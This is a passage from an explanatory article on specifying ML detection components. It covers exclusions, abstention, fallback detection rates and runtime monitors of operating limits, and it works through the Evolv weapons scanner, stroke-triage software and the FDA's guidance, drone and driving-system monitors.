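If the 50% is a fraction of students without weapons, a school of 1,000 has to do about 500 unnecessary searches every morning. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* describes the 50% as double the earlier rate, which would mean 250 searches before the change. At 30 seconds each, 500 searches take more than four hours of staff time. Evolv's chief executive claimed the scanner could process 1,000 students in 15 minutes, but finishing the searches in that time would take 17 people.

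The number of extra searches needed to find each additional knife is a more useful figure. The BBC reports that testers found the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, so it detected 58%. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be between about 39% and 76%. Suppose the rate is 58%, the higher setting raises it to 80%, and one student in 1,000 brings a knife each day. The school then finds one more knife every four or five days and does about 1,100 extra searches to find it. A school might accept that many searches, but it needs to know the number before it buys the scanners.

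The detection rate also varies between places, which the promise left out. Nolan told Education Week (2023) that the usual weapon in a high school is a knife. Suppose the scanner detects 95% of guns and 58% of knives. It would then detect 91% of all weapons in a stadium where nine out of ten are guns, but only 62% in a school where nine out of ten are knives.

A written exclusion for knives might have prevented the purchase. According to WIBX's *Utica Schools Will Phase out New $3 Million Weapons Detector*, Nolan said that Evolv had told the district the system was not designed to detect knives, but that his predecessor had told the school board it would stop all weapons. The board therefore approved the purchase without knowing about a limitation that others in the district knew. Evolv's chief executive has defended vague marketing by saying that details could help attackers and that the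 company tells customers the limitations privately. That is a reasonable argument for leaving an exclusion out of advertisements, but not out of the contract.

### The settlement and what followed

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows the company to make claims about detection, false alarms and staffing only if they are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence for them. Schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought many scanners. Evolv disagreed with the allegations and maintained that the inquiry was about past marketing and that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for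 Marketing*.

*Bunkers, AI and attack drones* (Katersky, Simpson and Bruggeman, 2025) reports that Evolv gained more than three dozen new school districts in 2025 and that Utica still used its scanners in several buildings. The injured student has sued the company. In a separate case, investors who accused Evolv of overstating the scanner's effectiveness asked a court in April 2026 for initial approval of a $15 million settlement, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

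Evolv (2026) now advertises "high confidence threat detection across real-world threats", with sensitivity levels that customers can select. This claim is more cautious than "all weapons", but a school still could not test it because it specifies no class of weapon and no rate.

### Chow's rule for abstaining

A component can abstain on a doubtful input and pass it to a person. The standard rule for when to do this goes back to Chow in 1957, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives its simplest form, in which abstaining has a fixed cost. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as abstaining, the component should abstain whenever its answer has more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, which means whenever its confidence is below 95%.

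Misses and false alarms usually have different costs. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule in a form that allows for this: abstain when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of abstaining. Suppose a missed fire costs 100 units, sending a crew to a false one costs 5, and having an analyst look at the image costs 1. If p is the probability of a fire, the component should

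- answer "no fire" if 100 × p < 1, so p is below 1%
- answer "fire" if 5 × (1 − p) < 1, so p is above 80%
- abstain in between.

The rule gives the lowest expected cost only if the probabilities are correct. A learned component estimates them, so its developers have to measure how much abstaining helps.

### The curve of error against answer rate

To measure this, a tester sorts the test inputs by the component's confidence and lets it answer only the 90% it is most confident about, then 80%, and so on. At each step, the tester records the answer rate (the fraction of inputs the component may answer) and the error rate among those answers. Researchers call the answer rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the covered share.

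The following invented table compares three models. Each makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs when it has to answer all of them.

| Answer rate | Errors mostly at low confidence | Confidence unrelated to errors | All errors at the highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 80% | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 10% | 17% |

Abstaining helps only the model in the second column. The model in the third column discards the same fraction of its right and wrong answers, so its error rate stays constant. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules, uses this as the baseline that a useful confidence score has to beat. The model in the last column gets worse because it abstains only on inputs it would have answered correctly.

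Real models are seldom that bad overall, but they can be wrong with high confidence about one class. The training labels for York's wildfire model probably marked hot roofs as fires, so training would not have lowered the model's confidence on them. Abstaining on low-confidence inputs would therefore probably have removed few of its false alarms in Tokyo.

Recalibrating the confidence scores to match how often the answers are right does not solve this. *COVER* (2026), a study of classifying sleep stages, points out that adjusting the scores without changing their order leaves the same inputs at the top. Recalibration can therefore help a developer choose the threshold for Chow's rule, but it cannot improve the curve.

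### Excluding a class or abstaining on an input

An exclusion applies to a class of inputs that people have described in advance, such as fires under cloud, so the fire service can plan a fallback before the season starts. Abstention applies to a single input during operation. Nobody has to describe the class beforehand, but the component has to be uncertain when it would otherwise be wrong. Either approach can suit fog. If a component confidently reports an empty road while a pedestrian in reflective strips is crossing it, only a written exclusion will warn anyone.

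Abstention can still hide missed cases in the same way as an exclusion. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a fire. The component abstains on 200 images, including 40 with fires, and detects 57 of the other 60 fires. Its answer rate is 80%, and it detects 95% of the fires in the images it answers. But if nobody looks at the 200 images it abstained on, it finds only 57% of all the fires, the same overall rate as in the first example. Its answer rate for images with fires is only 60%, because hard images are more likely to contain fires.

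Abstentions also reduce the guarantee when a requirement already has exclusions. If 60% of fires are covered cases, the component answers on 90% of those and detects 95% of the ones it answers, the overall rate is

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 51%

The requirement should specify whether an abstention on a covered case counts as a miss, because otherwise the component can meet almost any detection rate by abstaining more often.

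### How well abstention works now

Recent improvement comes more from better models than from better ways of abstaining. Some methods train a model jointly to answer and to abstain, but *COVER* attributes their gains mainly to a better classifier, citing a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues. *CHASE* (2026) cites several recent studies in which ordinary classifier scores, or signals from the training process, work well. A developer can therefore start with the model's plain confidence score and use a more complex method only if it improves the curve on new data.

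*CHASE* explains that a single score cannot by itself distinguish an ordinary error from an unfamiliar input or one with too little evidence, so developers cannot use it to choose between better training and another sensor.

Published curves are also hard to compare. Researchers often reduce a curve to the area under it, where lower is better, but they calculate the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that its method of calculating the area gives slightly larger values than another common one. The area includes answer rates that nobody would accept in practice. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also gives the error rates at answer rates of 80% and 90%, which are much easier to put in a requirement.

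Some methods can guarantee a maximum error rate among the answers, with a stated confidence. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the best-known earlier methods give this guarantee for a single target the developer fixes in advance. In the table, the best model made 6 errors in 600 answers at an answer rate of 60%. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is below about 2%, provided the developer chose the threshold before seeing the results, as in the 59-case test.

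Such a guarantee depends on later inputs resembling the sample. A component tested in summer may abstain too little in its first winter, so a runtime monitor should check for this.

### Figures to report together

Whoever writes a requirement can improve almost any one of these figures by making another worse. Excluding the hardest fires raises the detection rate for the rest, and a higher sensitivity finds more knives but leads to more searches. The figures therefore belong on the same page, each with its denominator. The figures below are an example for the invented fire detector. The false alarm figures assume 1,000 images a day, 100 of them with one fire each.

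| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Covered share | 60% of all real fires in a year (95% confidence interval: 53% to 67%), but 40% in winter |
| Detection rate for covered cases | At least 95%, counting abstentions as misses |
| Overall detection rate | At least 57% of all real fires in a year, and 38% in winter |
| Detection weighted by harm | At least 22% of preventable damage, if each excluded fire does five times as much as a covered one |
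| False alarms | At most 9 a day, which is 1% of images without a fire and up to 14% of reported fires |
| Answer rate | 90% of all images, and 85% of images with a fire |

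## Finding another way to catch the excluded cases

The hypothetical fire detector guarantees that a fire service will hear about 57% of its fires. If the service needs to hear about 95%, it still needs to after engineers narrow the component's requirement. Engineers have three options for the 430 fires in every 1,000 that the component may miss: use a fallback to catch them, restrict the use of the system so that such cases do not arise, or accept that nobody will detect them and record the risk openly.

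Restricting a system's use removes a danger only if the system creates it. Keeping a self-driving car parked in fog stops it from hitting anyone, but ignoring a fire-detection satellite on cloudy days does not prevent fires. Limiting the use of a detector of fires, weapons or strokes prevents misplaced trust, but the excluded cases still need a fallback or someone to accept the risk. An accepted risk should be recorded with its size and the name of the person who accepted it, such as 50 missed fires a year and the fire chief who agreed to them.

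### How good the fallback has to be

Let r be the fraction of the component's misses that the fallback detects. If the fallback looks for every fire, the two together detect this share of all fires:

0.57 + 0.43r

For the total to reach 95%,

r ≥ (0.95 − 0.57) / 0.43 = 0.88

The fallback therefore has to detect 88% of the fires that the component misses, which are mostly small, cool or hidden. If it detects only half of them, the total detection rate is 78.5%. Two fallbacks that miss fires independently need to detect 66% each, because together they would then miss 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, of these fires.

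A fallback that searches only for excluded fires needs a higher detection rate, because it never finds the 30 covered fires that the component misses. It has to detect 380 of the 400 excluded fires, or 95%.

For some checks, r is zero. The expert who looks at the images sent with York's wildfire alerts can reject a false alarm, but never receives an image of a fire the component missed. Late detections should not count towards r. If a hiker reports a fire after five hours, the system has still missed York's three-hour limit.

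### Causes that affect both

The fallback's ordinary detection rate can be used as r only if the two detectors miss fires independently. Suppose the fallback is an infrared camera on another satellite, which detects 98% of fires under a clear sky and none under cloud. If 100 of the 1,000 fires burn under cloud, the camera detects 882 fires, or 88%, which would be just sufficient if the misses were independent. But the component's requirement also excludes fires under cloud, so all 100 are among the 430 it may miss. The camera detects only 323 of those 430, or 75%. Together the two detect 893 fires instead of the expected 949, and the number that both miss more than doubles, from 51 to 107.

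A tester should therefore measure r on fires that the component missed. By the reasoning of the 59-case test, the fallback would have to detect 25 such fires without a miss to show that r is at least 88%. A fallback that works differently from the component is more likely to pass. For example, people on the ground can smell smoke even under cloud, although few people are awake in a remote forest at night.

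People and software can also share weaknesses. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) compared two readers and two AI systems on finding nodules in lung scans. When a nodule was in the central lung, among large vessels, the first reader's odds of finding it were 60% lower and the first AI system's were 65% lower. The second AI system had more trouble with very large masses and with patients who had ten or more nodules. The second reader showed no significant weakness of this kind. A hospital that used the first reader as a fallback would do better to choose the second AI system, even if both systems had the same average detection rate.

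### A separate target for each class of error

An average value of r conceals the problem with cloud. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, by Simon Burton, avoids this by setting two targets for each class of error, k. The model must reach a target VTₖ in tests, and the checks during operation must catch at least a fraction DCₖ of the errors that remain. Engineers call this fraction diagnostic coverage. In simplified form, Burton's argument is

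for every class k: (test result ≥ VTₖ) and (fraction caught ≥ DCₖ) ⇒ success rate of the whole system ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest acceptable success rate. The arrow represents an inference from samples, not a proof, and Burton wants evidence that makes this "leap of faith" as small as possible. The model does not specify target values because they depend on the system. The following table applies the idea to the fires and the infrared camera.

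| Class of fire | Real fires | Component may miss | Camera detects | Nobody detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 600 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Excluded, clear sky | 300 | 300 | 294 | 6 |
| Excluded, under cloud | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 430 | 323 | 107 |

Even a perfect camera would detect only seven more fires. The service would reach 95% if another fallback, such as a network of lookouts, detected 57 of the 100 fires under cloud.

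Burton warns that some classes of error, including misses, may have no effective check during operation. A check for implausible results can discard a pedestrian detection that lasts only one frame, but it cannot catch a pedestrian the component failed to detect, because there is no result to examine. Finding misses may take a separate sensor, such as a radar that shows where the camera should have detected something. Because false alarms are easier to filter out afterwards, developers can sometimes accept more of them from the model in return for fewer misses. They can also change the rest of the system, for example by making the car slow down in bad weather so that a weaker detector is good enough.

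### Software that flags blocked brain arteries

Hospitals already use software that has a list of covered cases and a human fallback. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often pull it out through a thin tube (thrombectomy), but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Hospitals look for the clot with CT angiography, an X-ray scan of arteries filled with dye. The software analyses the scan and alerts specialists within minutes if it finds a possible blockage.

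The internal carotid artery (ICA) carries blood up each side of the neck and continues into the middle cerebral artery. Doctors number the middle cerebral artery's segments outwards: M1 is the first stretch, M2 the branches after it divides, and M3 the smaller branches beyond. The anterior and posterior cerebral arteries supply other parts of the brain. At the back, two vertebral arteries join to form the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

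The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears each product for particular arteries. *Rapid LVO* and *Rapid CTA 360*, two clearance documents republished by the company Innolitics, list very different sets of arteries, although both products come from the same manufacturer. DAIC's *Qure.ai CTA Tools Gets FDA Clearance* (2025) and Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* (2025) describe two competitors.

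| Product | Clearance | Arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid LVO | May 2022 | ICA and M1 |
| Rapid CTA 360 | July 2025 | ICA, M1 to M3, anterior and posterior cerebral, basilar and vertebral |
| Qure.ai qER-CTA | October 2025 | ICA and M1 |
| Methinks CTA Stroke | October 2025 | Large arteries and as far as M2, according to the company |

Products still differ widely in 2026 in which arteries they cover. Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage now covers several medium-sized arteries, according to Innolitics, while Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* lists only M1 and the end of the ICA. Covering more arteries may reduce accuracy. In the manufacturer's tests, Rapid LVO detected 96% of blockages and correctly left 98% of the other scans unflagged, compared with 92% and 89% for Rapid CTA 360, which covers more arteries. The tests used different scans, so the added arteries may not explain the whole difference.

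Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke* describes software for CT scans taken without dye that hospitals must not use on anyone who has had brain surgery in the past six weeks or a stroke in the past four. The software is also not meant to detect matching blockages on both sides of the brain. A doctor can check a patient's history before using the software, but cannot know in advance that both sides are blocked. That exclusion therefore needs a fallback, as reflective strips did for the pedestrian detector.

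### The FDA's letter

The fallback for all these products is the physician who reads the scan. In its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the FDA reminded health care providers that the software only helps to decide which scans to read first. A scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and the software might not evaluate every artery. An imaging physician must still read every scan, flagged or not. The rules for this type of software already forbid it to remove a scan from the reading queue and require the label to describe situations in which it may fail.

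The FDA wrote the letter because information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know these limits. It warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. A missing flag can do harm even if a physician eventually reads the scan correctly, because flagged scans move ahead in the queue and the patient with the undetected clot waits longer.

Seventeen days after the letter, the manufacturer of Rapid LVO applied to change the wording of its intended use. According to Innolitics, the old wording was that the software flags suspected "Large Vessel Occlusion (LVO) findings", and the new wording specifies "ICA or MCA-M1", where MCA is the middle cerebral artery. The software had always looked only at those arteries. The timing suggests that the change was a response to the letter, and it shows that a manufacturer can put an exclusion in writing with little effort. Rapid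 LVO uses traditional programming instead of a learned component, so systems without machine learning can need a fallback too.

### Detection rates in two hospitals

In 2023 the FDA added a study to its letter. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined consecutive scans of patients with suspected strokes at two stroke centres, 704 from hospital A and 642 from hospital B. Each centre used a different FDA-cleared product. The study used the original radiology reports to establish whether each patient had a blockage and where.

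| Detection rate | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's figure | 97% | 87.8% |
| ICA and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| ICA, M1 and M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital A, the manufacturer described the software as assessing the ICA and the middle cerebral artery. M2 is part of that artery, so a doctor could easily have assumed that the 97% included M2. At hospital B, the manufacturer didn't name any arteries, so nobody could tell which row to compare with its 87.8%.

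The last row also puts an upper limit on the share of blockages that were in the ICA and M1. If the software at hospital A found none of the blockages elsewhere, those in the ICA and M1 made up 59.9 / 85.3, or 70%, of the total. It probably found some, so the true share was probably lower. For hospital B, the same calculation gives at most 65%.

To find 95% of all these blockages, the hospitals need their physicians to detect about 88% of the ones the software misses, as in the wildfire example. The study cannot show whether they do, because it used the physicians' reports as the correct answers. If both the software and the radiologist missed a blockage, the scan would count as healthy.

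Kunst and colleagues also report that the software produced no result for 79 scans (11%) at hospital A and 20 (3%) at hospital B. Unless the display distinguishes "no result" from "no suspected blockage", a doctor may mistake a failed analysis for a negative result.

Later studies confirm that detection depends on the blockage's location, and some show that a list of arteries is too coarse. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (2025) found a detection rate of 91.2% overall but 76.3% for blockages in M2 alone, at the same threshold. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026), a review, found only one study that tested software on blockages at the back of the brain. That software detected none of them, though the sample was so small that the true detection rate could be as high as 20%. The same software did very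 badly on one type of ICA blockage, while several products did well on another type, where the artery forks. A label that lists "ICA" therefore covers both a type that was detected well and one that was detected very badly.

Faster alerts may not help the patient. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* describes a randomised trial in four stroke centres in which flagging software brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. The trial found no significant improvement in how many patients could live independently after 90 days, but the result was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or harm.

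The most encouraging evidence that doctors can catch cases the software misses comes from *CATalyze-AI* (2026), a study of hospitals that transfer stroke patients to a larger centre. Of the 50 patients who had a thrombectomy after the software analysed their CT angiography, 14 had received a low probability of a blockage, so their doctors had evidently not relied on the software's result alone. The study does not show how many patients with a low probability should have had the procedure but did not.

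### Whether people make up for a stated limit

In its letter, the FDA assumes that physicians who know the limits will read unflagged scans carefully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested a similar assumption. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones, which most people can do well without help. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and made the same kind of mistake each time. The participants then judged another 25 samples alone.

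In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. Although the two percentages are equivalent, the students who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to keep making the AI's mistake once they worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this carry-over. The third experiment added a group that never used AI. This group made fewer errors than the people who had the AI and the warning, so the warning was only partly protective.

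Kunar and Watson (2023) looked directly at misses in an earlier study, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. They trained people with no medical background to find cancers in mammograms, some of which had red boxes around suspicious areas. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In the next experiment, the researchers gave a stronger warning, telling people that the boxes were often wrong and to ignore them. When a box marked the wrong place, these people missed fewer cancers than those who had been encouraged to use the boxes. They did no better when a cancer had no box at all.

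That last result matters most for excluded cases, because an unflagged stroke scan is like a mammogram with no box. The strong warning also reduced misses when cancers appeared in 50% of images but not when they appeared in 10%, although it still reduced false alarms at 10%. Cancers are rarer still in real screening. The experiments had only about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest benefit, but they provide no evidence that a warning makes people search harder where the software has flagged nothing.

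Medical training helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Those wrong suggestions came without a warning, but *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed bad advice even after they were told the system was unreliable.

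### Wording, placement and training

The experiments support stating a limit in terms of errors. At hospital A, "misses 40 of every 100 blockages in the large arteries" is likely to make doctors more careful than "detects 60%". A label could also include an instruction, such as "check the basilar artery in every scan". That seems sensible, but neither Vicente and Matute nor Kunar and Watson told participants which kind of case the tool would miss, so their results don't show how well such an instruction works.

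The timing of the software's result also matters. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer cancers if the boxes appeared after they had searched the image themselves. Stroke software cannot easily wait, because its purpose is to send an early alert, but a hospital could hide the result from the radiologist who writes the final report until they have read the scan. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with a message beside the mammogram and varied how certain it sounded. They found that changing the message affected cancer detection when cancers were rare. A message beside a stroke scan could also list the arteries that the software did not assess, so that the person who has to act on the exclusion would see it.

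Students probably need training most. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable, and it recommends teaching them early about the limits of AI. Neither result shows that such teaching would bring readers' performance back to its level without AI.

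A hospital should therefore not estimate the share of errors its physicians catch from a study of physicians who worked without the software. It could instead have a second radiologist reread a random sample of unflagged scans without seeing the first report, then count how many of the blockages in each artery the first radiologist had found. The second radiologist will also miss some, especially those that are hard for everyone to see, so the count would still make the fallback look slightly better than it is.

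## Keeping the system within its limits in use

A limitation of use protects people only if somebody notices that the system has reached it. The requirement for the invented pedestrian detector forbade drivers to switch the system on when fog reduced visibility below 200 metres, but few drivers can judge that distance. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which separately checks during operation whether an input lies within the stated limits. A monitor can enforce a limit on speed or location very reliably, but it cannot enforce most exclusions that concern the object itself, because it would have to detect the objects that the system cannot.

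### Limits a monitor can check

Monitoring is easiest when a limit concerns the surroundings and some other instrument measures them.

| Limit or exclusion | What the monitor needs | Can it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Only on mapped motorways | Satellite positioning and a map | Yes |
| Only by day | A clock or a light sensor | Yes |
| Only below 50 metres | Satellite positioning and the height of the ground | Yes |
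| Not in fog | A visibility sensor | Yes, at the sensor's position |
| No promise for fires under cloud | A way to recognise cloud | It can mark the cloud, but not the fires under it |
| No promise for pedestrians in reflective clothing | A detector for those pedestrians | No |
| No promise for clots in small brain arteries | A detector for those clots | No |

If engineers had a second sensor that could detect pedestrians in reflective clothing, they should use it as a fallback to brake for those pedestrians, not only to warn that the component might miss them.

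Camera images alone are a poor basis for some of the easy checks. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, give the example of a car that may drive itself only in Munich. A learned check is unlikely to tell pictures of Munich from pictures of other German cities, but a satellite positioning receiver can easily establish whether the car is in Munich. They recommend defining limits by what an image shows, such as the weather or pedestrians' features. That works for weather, but a limit on pedestrians' features runs into the problem of the reflective strips.

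A monitor also enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. Uber's car was within all of its stated limits in Tempe, so even a perfect monitor would have reported no violation.

### DLR's monitor for a landing air taxi

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built and flown a monitor that checks several limits at once. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A learned component looks for people in images from a camera that points straight down. The monitor has a sub-monitor for each of the following:

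| Sub-monitor | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 20 to 50 metres above the ground | A person covers fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | Up to 10 metres per second | Fast flight blurs the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of vertical | A tilted view changes a person's shape in the image |
| Location | Four overlapping zones on one airfield | The plain background resembles the training images |
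| Image properties | Ranges for brightness, saturation, entropy and edges | Extreme values suggest bad exposure, haze, low contrast or blur |

Satellite positioning gives the altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the height of the terrain, which it takes from a map. It calculates the image properties from the pixels. Entropy, for example, measures how varied the shades of grey are:

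H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the fraction of pixels with shade i. An image of a single shade has an entropy of 0, and one that contains all 256 shades equally has the maximum of 8. The edges score is the fraction of pixels at which the brightness changes sharply. For each property, Torens and colleagues used the values in the training images to set a threshold beyond which there were too few examples to trust the component. A "safety switch" marks the component's results as trustworthy only if every sub-monitor's limits are met.

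In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and used mannequins in place of people. The drone made twelve flights at different heights, speeds and camera angles and recorded 6,993 images. The team labelled a random 587 of these, which contained 684 mannequins. Across all the labelled images, the component detected 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. In those taken within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, it detected 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

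The limits therefore separate good conditions from bad ones quite well. But the 51% rate should not be expected in normal use, because six of the twelve flights were designed to break a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. The comparison also applies the limits together, so it does not show which matters most. Within the limits, the component still missed 13% of the mannequins. A monitor of this kind cannot reduce that figure, because those misses happen when no limit is broken.

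The lower height limit puts the component outside its operating conditions for the last 20 metres of every air taxi landing. Above that height it can check that the site is clear, but somebody could still walk onto the site during the final descent.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edges score never rose above 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.1 on the flights within the limits. The monitor could therefore recognise this fault easily, but only because the researchers had asked experts in advance which image properties might matter. The operating conditions for the aircraft as a whole also include good weather, which no sub-monitor measures; low saturation can at most suggest haze.

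### SMIRK, an earlier design

In SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system from 2022, the check was itself a learned component. Swedish researchers and companies built SMIRK as a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. They limited its operating conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how SMIRK decides whether to brake. When radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a learned detector examines the camera image. If it reports a pedestrian, the image goes to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then tries to rebuild it. Because the developers trained the autoencoder only on images from SMIRK's own surroundings, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference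 between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. As a last check, SMIRK applies a few fixed rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

Because the autoencoder runs after the detector, it can prevent braking for a traffic cone but can never find a pedestrian the detector missed. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later image, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once leaves that person without automatic braking.

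The developers switched the autoencoder off for objects within 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable. Their data requirements asked for pedestrians between 10 and 100 metres away, so close-ups may have been unfamiliar to it. At 70 km/h the car covers 10 metres in half a second, which leaves little time to brake anyway. A check that fails at close range would be a much bigger problem for a slow vehicle in a car park. The unfamiliar objects in the tests were simple shapes such as cubes and cones, whereas a real road has bins, deer and parked trailers.

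Two of SMIRK's developers later tried a different check on real driving images. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or person, and discarded the pixels whose output looked unusual. This greatly reduced the errors, even on images from other datasets, but left more of each image without a label. They suggest requirements for both quantities, for example an error measure of at most 15% with at least 50% of the pixels labelled. A driving system would also need a requirement on where the unlabelled pixels may be, because a small unlabelled patch of road matters more than half an image of unlabelled sky.

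### How a detector scores an unfamiliar input

Researchers call an input "out of distribution" if it comes from a different source or different conditions than the training data. A detector of such inputs gives every input a score and rejects those whose score passes a threshold. DLR's monitor scores simple image properties, and SMIRK's scores the error in a rebuilt image. The most widely used methods instead take their score from the trained model.

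One of these methods measures how far an input lies from the training examples. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, x, before it chooses a class. For each class, the developers calculate the average list in the training data, μ, and a table S of how the numbers vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is then

d = √((x − μ) S⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ)

If the list contained only one number, this would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 would have a distance of 3. For longer lists, the formula also accounts for unusual combinations of values. A height of 1.95 metres or a weight of 50 kilograms isn't very strange on its own, but it is strange for one person to have both. The detector calculates the distance to each class and uses the smallest.

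The other common method uses the model's confidence score for its answer, on the assumption that the score falls when an input is unfamiliar. Developers also use the score to make a component abstain on doubtful inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both methods have a flaw that better engineering cannot remove. A model trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If an aeroplane has one of those features, the model may confidently call it a dog. In one of their tests, they used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training had not required it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats, and when given one picture of a familiar kind and one of a dog, the distance ranked the dog as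 less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Larger models did better, but even the largest had an error of more than 5% that no method based on its features could remove. Training a model to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images helped it recognise most kinds of unfamiliar image. But it also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, which makes this training a poor choice for a car that has to recognise pedestrians in the rain.

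### What a monitor does to 1,000 inputs

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are outside its limits, and a monitor rejects 95% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. The monitor correctly rejects 95 inputs and wrongly rejects 45. It accepts the other 860, of which 5 are outside the limits, so the share of out-of-limit inputs that the component handles falls from 10% to 0.6%.

Published detectors of unfamiliar inputs perform much worse than this invented monitor. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, detectors that used confidence scores also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images. *TERMon* (2026), which describes a monitor for small devices, reports a stricter test that allowed false alarms on only 1% of familiar images, and the reference detector flagged 4.9% of images from an unfamiliar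 collection. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 inputs, treating "unfamiliar" as "outside the limits".

| Monitor | Inputs accepted | Of these, outside the limits | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| Invented example | 860 | 5 (0.6%) | 45 |
| Confidence score, using an acceptance rate of 60% | 915 | 60 (6.6%) | 45 |
| *TERMon*'s reference detector | 986 | 95 (9.6%) | 9 |

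The rates come from different models and images, so the table can't be used to rank the methods, but it shows that a developer who writes "the monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs" in a safety case should add a measured rate.

As with the weapons scanners, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs were outside the limits, the hypothetical monitor would reject nine or ten of them, along with about 50 that were within the limits. A pilot might soon start to ignore it.

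A weak detector can still be useful for detecting lasting changes. *TERMon*'s own monitor flagged 13.6% of the unfamiliar images and 1.03% of the familiar ones. That detection rate is too low to judge a single image, but 100 unfamiliar images would produce about 14 flags, compared with about one for 100 familiar images. Such a monitor could warn of a dirty lens or a bank of fog, but it would not help with a pedestrian who steps into the road for two seconds.

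### Unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well

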